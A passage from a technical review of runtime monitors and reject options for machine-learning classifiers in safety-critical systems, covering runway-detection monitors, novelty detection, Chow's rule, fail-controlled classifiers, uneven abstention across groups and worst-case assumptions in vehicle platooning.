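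| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Accepted images still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain and model-error | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors. Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains from different monitors as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But the last column shows that, with all three running, the system rejects 41 percent of images and 17.7 percent of those it accepts are still wrong, compared with 20.2 percent with no monitor.

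The residual hazard falls largely because the system answers less often. The domain monitor rejected 20.5 percent of images and had a safety gain of 4.6 percent, while rejecting the same share at random would give about 4.1 percent. The novelty monitor was also close to chance. Only the model-error monitor was clearly selective, since the system was wrong on 38 percent of the images that monitor rejected, nearly twice the overall error rate. The domain monitor is meant to enforce the conditions of use, however, and an aircraft outside them should not rely on the landing aid even when its answer happens to be right.

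The novelty monitor did better in a second experiment, in which Dario and colleagues corrupted the same images with excess brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. With the lightest noise, the network was wrong on 31.9 percent of images. The novelty monitor caught every error, but it rejected 99.8 percent of all images, including nearly all of those the network had handled correctly. At medium strength, one kind of blur made the network wrong on 38.6 percent of images but hardly changed the four measured properties, and the monitor missed about five errors in six. The model-error monitor did even worse under the heaviest noise, when the network was wrong on 81.6 percent of images and the monitor caught errors on only 4.7 percent of all images. The domain monitor could not have helped, because the corruptions did not change the recorded position and attitude of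 the aircraft.

Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because they expect such images to be rare. But they conclude that the monitors reduce the overall system's availability too much for safety-critical use.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The novelty monitor's weak result on ordinary images fits an argument in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). Researchers often test monitors by how well they recognise inputs that differ from the training data. Guérin and colleagues object that a safety monitor should find the classifier's wrong answers, and that an unfamiliar input is only a rough sign of one.

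Unfamiliarity is an imperfect proxy for error because a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. In one example, a network correctly classified 93.7 percent of ordinary test images and 80.4 percent after a moderate increase in brightness. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The same network also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images on which it had trained.

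Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones, using images they had already sorted into the two groups. They tested it on 27 collections of images, with two networks for each. TheLIKELY easiest case for such a detector is when the unfamiliar images show classes the network never learned, because every answer the network gives on them is wrong. Even then, in most tests the detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, and the errors it missed were all on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

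The choice of test also changes which monitor looks best. A box monitor like those used on the runways caught the largest share of errors among six methods, but it did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. A designer who picks a monitor by its score on unfamiliar images may therefore pick the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues recommend testing on the model's actual errors, which is easy to do with labelled data. They also found that a box monitor catches slightly more errors if its builders use only the training images that the network classifies correctly, which is why the boxes in the runway experiment enclosed only correct detections.

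### Why novelty detectors miss new things

Every real detector is worse than the simulated one because of what classifiers learn. The National Academies committee described deep-learning systems as "lazy" because they represent only the aspects of an image that the training task requires. The classifier in the pedestrian example learns what separates people, cyclists, vehicles and static objects. The features that would mark a deer on the road as something new may never have been useful for that task, so the network may not compute them. Its internal values for the deer can then resemble those for a familiar class, which leaves a monitor that reads them with nothing unusual to detect.

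In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard measure of distance from the training features separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped.

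Confidence is an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar images for a related reason. It reflects how sure the network is about which known class fits best, so a network that knows only cats and dogs can be very sure that an airplane is a cat rather than a dog. Familiar images can also produce low confidence, for example when they show several objects. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, setting each confidence threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images also passed.

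They then tried the usual remedies:

- **An "anything else" class.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.
- **Training the network to be unsure about a collection of odd images.** This improved the detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on known classes seen under changed conditions.
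- **Larger models.** These learn more features, but slowly. On a hard test set, even a detector that had seen examples of the unfamiliar images could not fully separate them from familiar ones using the features of the largest model.

Li and colleagues conclude that monitors built on an ordinary classifier cannot reliably detect new classes, whatever the scoring formula. This conclusion concerns new classes in general, so a designer who knows that deer matter, for example, can still collect pictures of deer and train for them, which makes deer a known class. The National Academies committee also noted that engineers can estimate a novelty detector's error rate only on novelties they have thought of. The estimate holds only if these represent the novelties the system will encounter, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

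### Cross-checks against sensors, physics and time

All the monitors that read the network's internal values share its view of the world. A cross-check brings in information from elsewhere.

The most independent evidence of a misclassification comes from another sensor, such as the radar. Dario and colleagues note that this redundancy is common in conventional safety monitoring but hard to arrange for complex vision tasks, where there is no simple alternative to a neural network. The second sensor also has to measure something that separates the two classes. Radar that detects movement doesn't help distinguish a motionless person from the signpost beside them, but a thermal camera might. For networks that combine several kinds of input, *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that a loss of confidence is considerably more common among misclassified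 samples than among correctly classified ones.

A system can use simple geometry to check whether a label is physically plausible. An object's real height is roughly its height in the image, in pixels, times its distance, divided by the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object that is 45 pixels tall and 40 metres away is 1.8 metres high. If the classifier labels an object a pedestrian and the calculated height is 7 metres, the label is suspect. This check can expose a signpost labelled as a person, but it can't catch the more dangerous error of labelling a person as a static object, because static objects can also be 1.8 metres high.

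Runways allow a stricter check because their dimensions are known. Valentin and colleagues cite earlier work that tests whether the predicted runway corners are geometrically consistent, meaning that some camera position and orientation could have produced all four. The test is possible because four corners give eight image coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the camera's position and orientation.

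Checking consistency over time also takes little computation. Dario and colleagues describe monitors that flag a label that changes between frames or an object that suddenly disappears. If an object's label alternates between "static object" and "pedestrian", the label is wrong at least some of the time. A steady label is only weak evidence that the classifier is right, because it tends to repeat its mistakes on similar frames. The monitors can also raise false alarms, for example when a cyclist dismounts and the label correctly changes to "pedestrian". Dario and colleagues add that such checks tend to be specific to one application and to require expert knowledge of it.

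### Detecting an error, judging it and correcting it

Most monitors stop at a flag. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, built a system that goes on to change the answer. Their main medical test used photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, four benign and three malignant. The method has three steps after the classifier has produced its seven probabilities:

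1. A small model reads the probabilities and predicts whether the classifier's answer is wrong.
2. If so, another small model predicts the type of error: a confusion within the benign or malignant group, or one between the two groups.
3. If it predicts a confusion between the groups, the system switches to the most probable class in the other group. Otherwise it keeps the original answer.

The extra steps take 0.1 milliseconds per image. On 1,512 test images, confusions between benign and malignant fell 34.1 percent, from 220 to 145. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates describe this as a reduction in dangerous diagnostic errors.

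Benign lesions labelled malignant fell from 153 to 75, but malignant lesions labelled benign rose from 67 to 70. The whole improvement therefore came from fewer false cancer findings, which spares patients worry and unnecessary procedures. Missed cancers are usually the more serious error. The method did reduce them on images of prostate tissue, from 136 to 115, so whether it reduces missed cancers depends on the data.

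The original classifier put 85.5 percent of lesions in the right group, and the correction system raised this to 90.4 percent. A simpler method achieved much of the same gain: the same type of network, trained from the start to choose only between benign and malignant, reached 89.4 percent.

### Why detecting an error does not supply the right answer

A system that can tell an answer is wrong may still be unable to give the right one. Correcting the answer is easiest when there are only two classes, as in the skin-lesion system, where a lesion that is certainly not benign must be malignant. With four classes, a system that rules out "static object" must still choose among pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle.

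In practice, a flagged answer may be correct. Let q be the share of flagged answers that are wrong. With two classes, switching every flagged answer repairs a share q and spoils a share 1 − q, so it helps only if q is above one half. With four classes and no clue as to which of the other three is right, a guess succeeds one time in three, so switching helps only if q/3 exceeds 1 − q, which means that q must be above three quarters. In the runway experiment, q was 38 percent for the best single monitor. Its flags were useful as warnings, but replacing every flagged answer with a different one would have spoiled more answers than it could repair.

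The theory of error-correcting codes distinguishes precisely between detecting an error and correcting it. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If the receiver gets 110, at least one bit flipped. The sender transmitted 111 if one bit flipped, or 000 if two did. The code can detect up to two flipped bits but can reliably correct only one.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a similar result for images that an attacker has altered. A detector that either rejects or correctly labels every image altered by up to ε can be turned into a classifier that correctly labels images altered by up to ε/2. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the unaltered original, which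 the detector accepts, is within this range. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, so its label must be correct.

The objection is therefore partly right, because a detector that good would provide enough information to correct for smaller alterations. But the search is far too slow to run on a real neural network, and the proof covers only deliberate alterations of limited size, not cases like a person in a dark coat. Tramèr used the result mainly to question published detectors. For 12 of the 14 he examined, the claimed performance would have implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

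Even without a correction, a flag on "static object" is useful, because slowing down suits a pedestrian and a cyclist alike.

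## Withholding the answer

When a system detects that a label may be wrong, it usually can't supply the right one, but it can withhold the label. This is an omission, and a classifier that can omit answers is called a selective classifier. In the pedestrian example, the planner would receive a report of an object of unknown class beside the signpost. Omissions also have drawbacks, such as slowing down for signposts, so the designer has to decide how doubtful a label must be before the system withholds it.

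### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow solved this problem in 1957, in work on machines that read printed characters. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs c_w and an omission costs c_r. If the classifier's chosen class is right with probability p, delivering it costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while withholding it always costs c_r. Withholding is therefore cheaper when

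1 − p > c_r / c_w.

No other rule has a lower average loss, because this one chooses the option with the lower expected loss for each input. If a wrong answer has a loss of 100 and an omission has a loss of 2, the ratio is 0.02, so the system should deliver only answers with a confidence above 0.98. At a confidence of 0.95, delivering has an average loss of 5, compared with 2 for withholding. At 0.99, the average loss from delivering falls to 1.

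The table applies these costs to 10,000 imaginary labels whose confidence is accurate. The classifier's confidence is 0.60 for 100 of them, 0.90 for 300, 0.97 for 600 and 0.999 for the other 9,000.

| Labels withheld | Omissions | Expected errors delivered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97 | 9,700 |
| Confidence 0.60 | 100 | 57 | 5,900 |
| Confidence 0.90 and below | 400 | 27 | 3,500 |
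| Confidence 0.97 and below | 1,000 | 9 | 2,900 |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

As the rule predicts, the cost is lowest in the fourth row, where the threshold lies between 0.97 and 0.999. The first 100 omissions prevent 40 errors, but the 600 omissions added in the fourth row prevent only 18. Chow quantified these diminishing returns in 1970. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, the slope of the curve that plots errors against omissions equals the rejection threshold. At a rejection threshold of 0.02, it takes 50 more omissions to prevent one more error. Those omissions cost 50 × 2 = 100, the same as the error, so further omissions don't reduce the total cost.

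### Errors with different costs

Giving every error the same penalty doesn't suit the pedestrian classifier, because labelling a person as a post is far worse than labelling a post as a person. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a version of the rule that allows for different penalties. The system withholds an answer when the answer's expected loss, summed over everything the object might be, is at least as large as the penalty for withholding it.

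Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for labelling a person "static object", 5 for labelling a post "pedestrian" and 2 for withholding the label. If the classifier assigns a probability of 99.5 percent to "static object" and 0.5 percent to "pedestrian", delivering "static object" has an expected penalty of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so the system should withhold it. If the classifier assigns 70 percent to "pedestrian" and 30 percent to "static object", delivering "pedestrian" has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the system should deliver it. A single confidence threshold for both labels would get at least one of these cases wrong.

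The penalty for withholding an answer can also depend on the situation. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) represents this by letting the penalty vary with the input. Slowing down does little harm on an empty street, but it is more dangerous with a lorry close behind. If the penalty for withholding an answer rises from 2 to 20 and the penalty for an error stays at 100, the confidence required to answer falls from 0.98 to 0.80.

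Designers often cannot assign a numerical penalty to an omission. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative in which they cap the error rate among delivered answers and deliver as many answers as the cap allows. With a cap of 0.3 percent, the system in the table would withhold 400 labels, leaving 27 errors among 9,600 answers. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) covers the opposite case, which Chow also solved in 1957, where the designer caps the share of omissions because whatever processes them has limited capacity. A cap of 1 percent would allow only the first 100 omissions and leave 57 errors.

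### When the confidence is wrong

Chow assumed that the system knows the true probability of each class. These probabilities are usually unknown in real problems, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out, so the system has to use the classifier's own confidence instead. How well the rule works then depends on how well that confidence is calibrated. If it is perfectly calibrated, answers given with a confidence of 0.99 are right 99 percent of the time.

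Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.99 to 10,000 labels, but only 95 percent of them are right. Under the rule, the system delivers them all. The designer expects 100 errors at a total cost of 10,000, but there are 500, which cost 50,000. Withholding them all would have cost only 20,000. Confidence that is too low can also raise the total cost. If a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.97 to 10,000 labels and 99.5 percent of them are right, the system withholds them all at a cost of 20,000, when delivering them would have cost 5,000.

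Engineers can correct such errors by comparing the reported confidence with the share of right answers on labelled data. In the first example, they would lower 0.99 to 0.95, and the rule would then withhold those labels. But most such corrections adjust the confidence values without changing how they rank the answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows why this limits their value. If a person is mislabelled with a confidence of 0.99 and a post is correctly labelled with 0.97, any threshold that withholds the wrong label also withholds the right one, both before and after a correction that preserves their order.

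Rabanser and Papernot compared selective classifiers with an ideal one that always withholds its wrong answers first. If a classifier is right on 90 percent of inputs, the ideal version could answer 90 percent of them without error. Real classifiers fall short because of ambiguous images, overly simple models, confidence scores that rank answers in the wrong order, small test sets, imperfect training, and conditions that have changed since training. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they tried temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all of a network's scores by one number. It improved calibration but hardly narrowed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it the most, because this changes the order of the answers.

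They also tested classifiers under changed conditions, using corrupted photographs and tissue images from a different hospital. The gap widened as the change grew more severe, because the classifiers were now confident about many of their wrong answers. A threshold set on clear-weather images may therefore let many more errors through in fog.

A classifier can also be overconfident about one class and not about another. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Chow's rule can also fail on objects from outside the known classes, such as a deer on the road. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that in some of these cases, the rule accepts every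 input when applied only to the known classes, although the best policy would reject them all.

### Fail-controlled classifiers

Chow's rule uses only a probability, but a system can have other reasons to withhold an answer, such as a damaged image. In 2024, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, proposed a general design for classifiers used in critical systems. A fail-controlled classifier combines an ordinary classifier with extra components that try to omit all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. They described five ways to build one:

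- **Self-checking classifier.** The classifier itself produces a trust score along with the label, for example from the distance between the input and the boundary between two classes.
- **Watchdog timer.** A timer measures how long the classifier takes and rejects an answer that arrives unusually early or late. This adds almost no computation, but it detects few kinds of error, and engineers have to retune it whenever the hardware changes.
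- **Input check.** A separate component looks for damaged, manipulated or unfamiliar inputs and can reject them before the classifier runs.
- **Output check.** A component examines the probabilities the classifier has produced and rejects the answer if the highest one is too low or if they are spread too evenly over the classes.
- **Safety wrapper.** A component combines evidence from before, during and after classification. In the experiments, it rejected an answer whenever either the input check or the output check did.

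Each answer from a fail-controlled classifier is right or wrong, and the system either delivers or omits it, so there are four possible outcomes, each with its own probability. The table gives these probabilities for a safety wrapper that Zoppi and colleagues built around a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The classifier's task was to distinguish attacks from normal traffic in CICIDS18, a computer-network dataset.

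| | Right | Wrong | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 73.30% (α_w) | 2.25% (ε_w) | 75.55% (1 − φ) |
| Omitted | 14.37% (φ_c) | 10.08% (φ_m) | 24.45% (φ) |
| Sum | 87.67% (α) | 12.33% (ε) | 100% |

The bottom row describes the original classifier, with accuracy α and error rate ε. The wrapper can only move answers from the top row to the middle one, so α_w + φ_c = α and ε_w + φ_m = ε. Zoppi and colleagues summarised performance with two ratios. The first, φ_m / ε, is the share of errors that the wrapper catches, here about 82 percent. The second, φ_m / φ, is the share of omissions that were errors, here about 41 percent. The other 59 percent of omissions were correct answers.

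The 2.25 percent figure, like the residual hazard in the runway experiment, is a share of all inputs. The receiving system acts only on delivered answers, and the error rate among those is 2.25 / 75.55, or about 3.0 percent.

### What the experiments found

Zoppi and colleagues tested input checks, output checks and safety wrappers. They left out the timer, whose results depend on the hardware, and the self-checking design, which common classifiers don't support. They removed some kinds of attack or fault from the training data but kept them in the test data, to imitate the unexpected problems a classifier can meet in service.

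The best results came from MetroPT, a dataset of failures in a metro control system, in which oil leaks appeared only in the test data. An input check reduced one classifier's errors from 12.57 to 0.13 percent of all inputs. The check withheld 12.51 percent of answers, more than 99 percent of which were wrong. In a 2025 journal version of *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues repeated the experiments with more classifiers and different input checks. Their best input checks caught 99.8 percent of the errors on MetroPT, again withholding very few correct answers.

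These results depend on how the test was built. Unfamiliar data made up 12 percent of the MetroPT test set, and one of the 2025 input checks rejected all of it. Almost all of the classifier's errors were evidently on this data, so finding unfamiliar inputs was nearly the same as finding errors. In the network data, 20 percent of the test set was unfamiliar, but the random forest was wrong on only about 12 percent of inputs, so a check that rejects unfamiliar traffic has to discard many correct answers. Khokhar and colleagues do not state which unfamiliar examples they used to train their input checks. If these included oil leaks, the checks would probably do worse on a fault that was new to both them and the classifier.

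On the network data, the 2025 safety wrapper performed much like the earlier one. It cut the random forest's errors from 12.3 to 2.5 percent of inputs and withheld 22.3 percent of answers. Of the withheld answers, 43.9 percent were wrong. Among delivered answers, the error rate was about 3.2 percent. Khokhar and colleagues consider this result far from optimal and think the wrapper may withhold too many answers.

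Whether the safety wrapper's omission rate is too high depends on the costs in Chow's rule. In the 2024 experiments, an output check on the same random forest omitted 9.71 percent of answers and left errors on 3.90 percent of inputs. Its threshold came from the classifier's confidence values on separate data. The safety wrapper in the table omitted another 14.74 percent of answers and removed errors on another 1.65 percent of inputs, or about nine more omissions for each error removed. The wrapper is the better choice if an error costs more than about nine times as much as an omission. If an error costs 100 and an omission costs 2, the average cost per input is about 2.7 with the wrapper and 4.1 with the output check. If an error costs only five times as much as an omission, the output check has the lower average cost.

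A fixed threshold worked badly across different classifiers. Khokhar and colleagues set the output check to reject every answer with a confidence below 0.8. It rejected nothing from a single decision tree, whose confidence was always 1. For logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, the same threshold cut errors on the network data from 24.5 to 1.7 percent of inputs but rejected 62.1 percent of answers. An output check can also catch unfamiliar inputs only if the classifier's confidence falls on them, and the random forest's rarely did. On each of the three tabular datasets, its output check rejected at most 4 percent of unfamiliar inputs, while an input check rejected 82 to 100 percent.

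The image experiments used photographs of flowers, food and facial expressions, some of them rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered. *Crafting ML components in safety critical systems* (Bondavalli, 2024) lists averages for one network. The output check omitted 32.7 percent of answers and delivered wrong ones for 5.1 percent of images. About half or more of the omitted answers were right. The input check omitted only 3.2 percent of answers and delivered wrong ones for 18.1 percent of images. The 3.2 percent figure is hard to reconcile with another result in both sources, that the same input check rejected 83 to 99 percent of the unfamiliar images. Khokhar and colleagues put these images at a fifth of the test set, so the check should have omitted at least 16 percent of all answers. The figures for input checks on images are therefore less reliable than those for tabular data.

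The journal version also tested combinations of several fail-controlled classifiers. Voting, which omits an answer unless enough classifiers agree, left the fewest errors overall. Stacking, in which another classifier learns to combine their outputs, was the only design that raised the number of right answers, and only on tasks with two classes, "normal" and "anomalous". There, the combining classifier could learn that a rejected input was probably an anomaly. Recovery blocks try the classifiers one after another until one gives an answer instead of rejecting the input. When the last classifier was the decision tree that never rejects anything, the combination omitted no answers on tabular data, but it also answered every unfamiliar input.

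### Why an omission is easier to design for

Zoppi and colleagues distinguish content failures, in which a component delivers a wrong value, from omission failures, in which it delivers no value. The planner can detect an omission when it happens, unlike a wrong label. The designer can specify a response to the message "class unknown" and test that response by making the classifier omit answers, in any situation and as often as necessary.

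Components of traditional railway systems already exchange messages in fixed cycles, and the system treats a component as faulty if it stays silent for many cycles in a row. Khokhar and colleagues think fail-controlled classifiers would suit these systems well, because repeated omissions would make the system stop the component and enter a safe state. Aircraft designers instead have to find a way for the aircraft to keep operating without the answer.

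In both cases, the problem passes to the receiving system, which needs a safe action it can take in time without the label. It also has to cope with the number of omissions. If a classifier labels an object ten times a second and omits 1 percent of its answers, the planner receives one omission every ten seconds on average. At the safety wrapper's omission rate of 22.3 percent, it would receive more than two a second.

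Like errors, omissions tend to come in runs, so the planner may have no label for several seconds. On a wet night it may lose the labels of many objects at once, when its other sensors are also at their weakest. An omission then does more harm than the designer assumed when setting the threshold.

When a self-driving car's classifier withholds an object's class, it should still report clearly that something is there, with its position and size. If the planner deletes every object that has no class, an unclassified person disappears from the car's map, which is at least as dangerous as the wrong label.

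### Omissions that fall unevenly

A selective classifier can reduce errors on average and still make them more common for some people or in some conditions. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on five sets of photographs, X-rays and texts. In each set, a coincidence in the training data improved the model's accuracy on most examples and hurt it on the rest. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose illness may still be undiagnosed and untreated.

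Withholding uncertain answers does not help such patients if the model is confidently wrong about them. Suppose that, among 100 patients without tubes, the model is confident about 50 and right about 20 of them, and unsure about the other 50 and right about 30 of them. Its accuracy is 50 percent if it answers for everyone, but 40 percent if it withholds the uncertain answers. Jones and colleagues likewise found that, in a task on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model withheld more answers. In another task, on whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half of all answers raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group, while the second-worst group rose from 77 to 95 percent.

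A system can also withhold answers more often for some groups of images than for others. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three image-text matching models on pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. It measured confidence by the gap between the two highest class scores and set one threshold for all images, meant to let the models answer about 80 percent of them. In the combination of bird and background answered least often, the share of images answered was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share, depending on the model. One model answered 82 percent of all images but only 60 percent in one of the four combinations.

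The background was at least part of the cause. When Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds onto new backgrounds, the score gap changed 1.4 to 1.7 times as much when the type of background changed as when it stayed the same. A car's classifier might likewise omit more labels for pedestrians in unusual surroundings, such as on a motorway.

Using the highest score alone, instead of the gap, reduced the unevenness to between 4 and 6 points but raised the error rate among answered images by about 2 points. On a second set of images, with 60 kinds of object in six kinds of setting, it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points, and for one model it spread omissions no more evenly than adding random noise to the original score could. No single score was best on both sets. The study grouped images by background and setting, so its figures don't show how such models would treat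 different groups of people.

Other work suggests that a similar problem can arise when classifiers make predictions about people. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold withholds answers most often for the smallest subgroups, which tend to be minorities. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers decisions in which the decision-maker sees the model's prediction only when the model is confident. If the model is less certain about under-represented groups, the decision-maker must judge members of those groups without its help more often, which may widen existing disparities.

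Engineers therefore need to measure omissions and errors separately for each group and condition that matters. Jones and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they trained models to reach similar accuracy in every group before any omissions, withholding uncertain answers improved accuracy in all groups. The training method requires each example to be labeled with its group, so it can't be used for a group that nobody has identified.

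## Acting on a cautious assumption instead

A planner that receives the message "class unknown" still has to choose a speed and a path. It can assume that the object belongs to the most dangerous plausible class and plan for that. The car keeps moving, and the classifier doesn't have to identify the object correctly as long as it still includes the dangerous class among the possibilities.

### An unidentified object ahead

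For an upright object of unknown class beside the road, the cautious assumption is that it is a person who may step into the road. The possible movement matters as much as the class, because there is little reason to slow down for a person who will stand still. In the pedestrian example, the car would slow from 50 to 20 km/h and leave more room. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 4 metres from 20 km/h, not counting reaction time.

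Slowing down also gives the car time to get a better view. The National Academies committee recommended moving closer to the unidentified object 100 metres ahead to get that view, and it expects the best policy under uncertainty to combine extra sensing with more cautious actions. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.8 metres tall is 18 pixels high at 100 metres and 90 pixels high at 20 metres. The closer picture shows more detail, so the classifier may correct an error that it would probably repeat on another picture taken from 100 metres. If the object turns out to be a post, the car speeds up again.

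In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle (KPBS, 2019). According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system classified her as a stationary "other" object outside the car's path about 5.2 seconds before impact. At 45 mph, the car was then roughly 105 metres away, and braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in about 51 metres. By the time the system recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to brake safely. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so the car might not have slowed in time even if the system had classified her as a pedestrian.

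### Finding the dangerous direction

Which value is most dangerous depends on how the system uses it, so it is not always obvious. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) studies one vehicle following another in a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together. A learned model estimates the friction between the leading vehicle's tyres and the road. This is regression, where the output is a number instead of a class, but the same logic applies to classes.

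The follower has to keep at least this distance:

d_safe = v_F ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_F + a_acc ρ)² / (2 a_F) − v_L² / (2 a_L)

If the result is negative, the formula sets it to zero. The symbols are:

- **v_F** and **v_L**: the speeds of the follower and the leader.
- **ρ**: the follower's reaction time.
- **a_acc**: the follower's maximum acceleration during the reaction time.
- **a_F**: the deceleration that the follower is sure to achieve.
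- **a_L**: the hardest deceleration that the leader might achieve.

The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance, including the distance it covers before it starts to brake. The last term is the leader's braking distance. The leader's deceleration, a_L, is the smaller of its maximum braking force divided by its mass and the limit set by the road's grip, μ_L × g. μ_L is the leader's friction coefficient, and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s².

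In most driving decisions it is dangerous to assume too much grip, but for the vehicle ahead it is dangerous to assume too little, because the follower then expects the leader to take longer to stop than it will. Suppose both vehicles travel at 70 km/h and the model estimates the leader's friction coefficient at 0.6 when it is actually 0.8. The formula then subtracts a braking distance of 32 metres instead of 24, so the follower drives 8 metres too close. The cautious assumption is therefore the highest friction the leader could have, which Groß and colleagues set at 1.1.

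### Four patterns for handling the uncertainty

Always assuming a friction of 1.1 is safe but wastes space on wet or snowy roads. Groß and colleagues propose four components that can go between the model and the distance formula. Each uses u, the estimated probability that the true friction is higher than a given value.

- **Uncertainty supervisor:** The model supplies one friction value and its u. If u is above a fixed limit, the supervisor replaces the value with 1.1.
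- **Adaptive uncertainty supervisor:** This works the same way, but the limit depends on the situation. It could be looser at very low speed, for example, where a rear-end collision does less harm.
- **Safety margin selector:** The model supplies u for every possible friction value, and the selector chooses a value high enough to bring u within a fixed limit.
- **Adaptive safety margin selector:** This combines the full distribution with a limit that depends on the situation.

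A supervisor works like a rejection threshold, but it supplies a worst-case value instead of withholding an answer. It can only accept or discard the estimate, while a selector can add as much margin as the uncertainty requires. If the model's estimate is 0.8 with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 0.02, a limit of one in a million requires a margin of 4.75 standard deviations. The selector then uses about 0.90, well below 1.1.

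A developer could abuse limits that depend on the situation by dividing driving into situations so narrow that none seems to need strict protection. Groß and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 forbids inappropriately lowering the required safety level by dividing situations too finely.

They compared the patterns in a simulation, using a reaction time of 0.1 seconds for an automated platoon and 0.8 seconds for a more human-like response. The table gives the average distance the follower must keep.

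| Method | Average friction assumed | Distance at 0.1 s | Distance at 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case at all times | 1.100 | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| One uncertainty estimate for all situations | 1.060 | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 1.011 | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 1.000 | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 0.922 | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
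| Adaptive safety margin selector | 0.913 | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best pattern saves 4.3 metres at both reaction times, because the leader's friction affects only the last term of the formula. That is 29 percent of the shorter distance and 13 percent of the longer one. Using the full distribution saves about 2 metres compared with the basic supervisor, and adapting the limit saves only about 0.3 metres more.

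These figures come from assumed distributions, not from a trained model or road measurements. Both vehicles drove at the same speed, between 60 and 80 km/h. Typical friction ranged from 0.8 on dry asphalt to 0.14 on ice or standing water, and the standard deviation of the estimates ranged from 0.02 in perfect conditions to 0.075 on ice. A driver supervised the system half the time, which raised the acceptable u from one in a million to one in 100,000. The assumed weather frequencies add up to 465 days a year, so they make sense only as relative weights. The simulation calculated u from the same distribution that generated the friction, so the uncertainty estimates were correct by construction. It measured distances but did not simulate braking or collisions.

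An inaccurate model brings no benefit. With a typical friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, none of the patterns improved on the worst-case assumption. A limit of one in a million would give a cautious value of about 1.4. This is above the physical maximum, so the selector uses practically the same value as a system with no model, 1.1. Groß and colleagues found that very accurate models reduced the distance substantially and the exact limit then hardly mattered.

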